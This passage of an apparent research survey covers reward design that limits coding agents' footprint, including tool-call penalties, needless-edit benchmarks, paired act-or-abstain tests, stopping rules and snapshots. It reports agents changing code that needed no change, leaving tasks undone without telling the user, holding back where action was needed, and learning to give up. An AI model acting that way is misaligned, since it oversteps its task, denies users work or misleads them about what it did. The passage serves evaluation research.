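where *d* is the share of attempts that failed, *m* is the number of tool calls and *n* is the fewest calls in any correct attempt. An attempt without calls has no deduction. Suppose an attempt makes two calls more than the minimum and β is 1, as in the main experiments. If only 2 of the 16 attempts are correct, it keeps 89% of its reward. If 14 are correct, it keeps 24%. The penalty therefore grows as the agent masters the question. This also limits the damage from a lucky guess without tools, because the penalty stays small while most attempts fail.

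On average across nine sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with EAPO scored a relative 7.3% higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO and made 18.3% fewer tool calls. The reduction came entirely from the knowledge questions, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08. On mathematics, calls rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99.

These results don't directly test the claim about early penalties. Chen and colleagues removed the whole penalty in one comparison, but they didn't apply it at full strength from the start. Part of the accuracy gain comes from a separate change that gives some tokens more weight in training. OTC-PO's collapse isn't clear evidence for the claim either, because the model had trained for hundreds of steps before it stopped using tools.

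*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) offers some indirect support. It trains a model to judge code and compares ways of penalizing long responses. With a penalty that always applied, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7 and the success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. The paper's preferred version penalizes only long, high-scoring attempts, and only when at least a quarter of the attempts in a group share the top score.

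In coding, the counterpart to EAPO's attempts without tools is an attempt that changes nothing, which can succeed only if the task requires no change.

### Tasks that need no change

When *N* is known to be zero, every change is excess and the trainer has nothing to estimate. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) uses such tasks. Its benchmark, FixedBench, consists of 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified with the developer's fix already applied. The agent still receives the original bug report. It may add tests, comments or documentation, but any change to the program's code counts as a failure.

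Five models made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The instructions made a large difference. The researchers also gave two of the models 150 issues with an incorrect or incomplete fix, where leaving the code alone was the wrong choice. The table shows how often each model left the code alone:

| Instructions | Fixed: Sonnet 4.6 | Fixed: GPT-5.4 mini | Badly fixed: Sonnet 4.6 | Badly fixed: GPT-5.4 mini |
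|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Telling the models they could leave the code alone improved their results on issues that were already fixed, but it also made them leave more broken code alone. When given only the bug report, both models were more likely to leave badly fixed code alone than correct code, by about 6 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and 17 for GPT-5.4 mini. The two sets of issues differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests much of the models' apparent restraint didn't come from recognizing that the work was done.

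Sonnet 4.6 made useful checks more often in attempts where it correctly left the code alone than in attempts where it edited the code. It more often looked at the project's change history (63.8% against 31.4%), tried to reproduce the bug first (49.2% against 30.0%), and added a test (69.2% against 41.4%). A penalty on every command or added line would discourage these checks.

Tasks with an *N* of zero should therefore come with similar tasks that do need work. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same but was more cautious. Gemini acted correctly in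 90.5% of the cases that called for action and held back correctly in 65.4% of the others, while Claude's rates were 76.5% and 79.0%.

Liu and colleagues also require the agent to say that it is holding back. In 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took no forbidden action but never told the user that it had left the task undone. A check that counted only changes would have classified these runs as successes.

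### Can agents stop once they have finished?

Agents also have to recognize when their own work is complete. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 6,000 attempts by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, then ran hidden tests on the intermediate patches to see what would have happened if the agent had stopped earlier.

In the agent software mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average after its own tests first passed. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those attempts, but the agent submitted the patch it already had in 80% to 87% of them. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that stopping agents when their tests first passed barely changed their patches. Most of the later work is therefore surplus when measured in tokens or calls, but not when measured in changed code.

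Stopping the agent at the first pass saved 24% to 31% of the total cost but lowered the success rate by up to 3.9 percentage points on new tasks. A more cautious rule stops the agent once the same patch has passed twice. In 386 new attempts, it saved 22.8% and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point. The experiment was meant to rule out a loss of more than 2 points, but the result wasn't precise enough.

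They break the loss down as follows:

lost success = share of attempts stopped × share of those whose patch would have changed later × net repairs per change

Suppose a rule stops 80% of attempts, 40% of those would have changed their patch, and the changes would have repaired more patches than they broke, by a margin of 8% of the changed patches. The rule then lowers the success rate by 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.08, or about 2.6 points. If only 10% would have changed their patch, the loss is 0.6 points. This difference roughly explains why the cautious rule lowered Qwen3.6-27B's success rate by 2.8 points in SWE-agent, a different agent program, but by only 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised the success rate.

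Yang and colleagues also trained the agent to stop by itself, using its earlier attempts cut off at the second pass. Across six training seeds, this reduced cost by 30.0% and lowered the success rate by 1.2 points on average, with individual seeds ranging from a 3.1-point loss to a 1.2-point gain. When they cut the attempts off at random earlier points instead, the agent learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks. Training therefore has to tie stopping to evidence that the work is complete.

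### Fifty files in one call

A count of tool calls can miss most of what an agent does, because one call can run a script that changes fifty files. Suppose a task needs changes to two files and three attempts pass the tests. The table compares the OTC-GRPO formula, applied to calls, with a penalty of 0.05 per unneeded file, capped at 0.5:

| Attempt | Calls | Files changed | Reward based on calls | Reward based on files |
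|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both files, edits each and runs the tests | 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Does the same work in one script | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Runs a script that changes fifty files | 1 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The penalty on calls favors the script that changes fifty files over the careful attempt. Bundling is often sensible, as in the middle row, but counting calls doesn't distinguish between the two scripts.

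Agents commonly bundle operations in this way. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated office work. When the agents had only a command shell, the median call on one benchmark contained four commands, and 67.8% of calls on another contained loops or similar instructions. On the first benchmark, exact repeats made up 16.2% of calls when agents used separate tools, but only 0.3% when they used the shell. Mak and colleagues suggest that the shell lets agents put repeated operations into one call. A penalty on repeated calls would miss repetition within a single call.

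Counts by tool type have the same problem. In *Code4Scene* (2026), where agents build and edit 3D scenes, none of the four agents examined called the tool for moving objects. They moved objects with Python scripts instead.

Comparing the environment before and after an attempt avoids this. *Agent-Diff* (2026) lists every record that was added, deleted or updated, and fails the attempt if anything changed beyond what the task calls for. The number of calls the agent made doesn't affect the result. But the comparison misses reads, changes the agent later reversed, and effects outside the recorded environment, such as an email sent through another company's service. To catch those, the trainer needs logs from the sandbox, because a log of tool calls may show only that a script ran.

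### Should reading, testing and backups be free?

When the aim is to limit changes, trainers usually shouldn't penalize reading. *AgentSkiller* (2026), for example, accepts extra searches that don't harm the environment. But unpenalized reading can become wasteful. Ye and colleagues, whose reward also penalizes the agent for evidence it never obtained, judged that about two-thirds of the calls in a sample of research attempts were removable. A high cap on reads would stop endless searching without making the agent weigh whether to open each file. For sensitive material, such as credentials or private messages, the trainer should instead penalize the first unauthorized read, even if it happens inside a script.

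Tests deserve similar treatment. Agents' own tests are useful to whoever maintains the code, and they are associated with better results. In *CodeMidas* (2026), attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task. The checks may not have caused the difference, but the result is a good reason not to discourage them. If cost matters, a trainer could apply a small penalty for rerunning the same tests on unchanged code after they have passed twice. A test that alters a shared database or sends real messages should count as a change like any other.

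Backups can be exempt from the penalty under the same conditions as in a data migration. A trainer could also require a backup before an irreversible change, so that an agent loses reward for skipping it.

Alternatively, the software around the agent can save the old state. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot before any destructive action, and *Planarian* (2026) argues that agents need a way to roll back their mistakes. The agent then doesn't have to make its own copies, and the snapshots don't count toward its footprint. But an agent trained with automatic snapshots may learn to skip backups even on systems without snapshots. The trainer should therefore tell the agent whether snapshots are available and include tasks without them. Snapshots also can't recall a sent email or undo a payment, so those actions still need a check beforehand.
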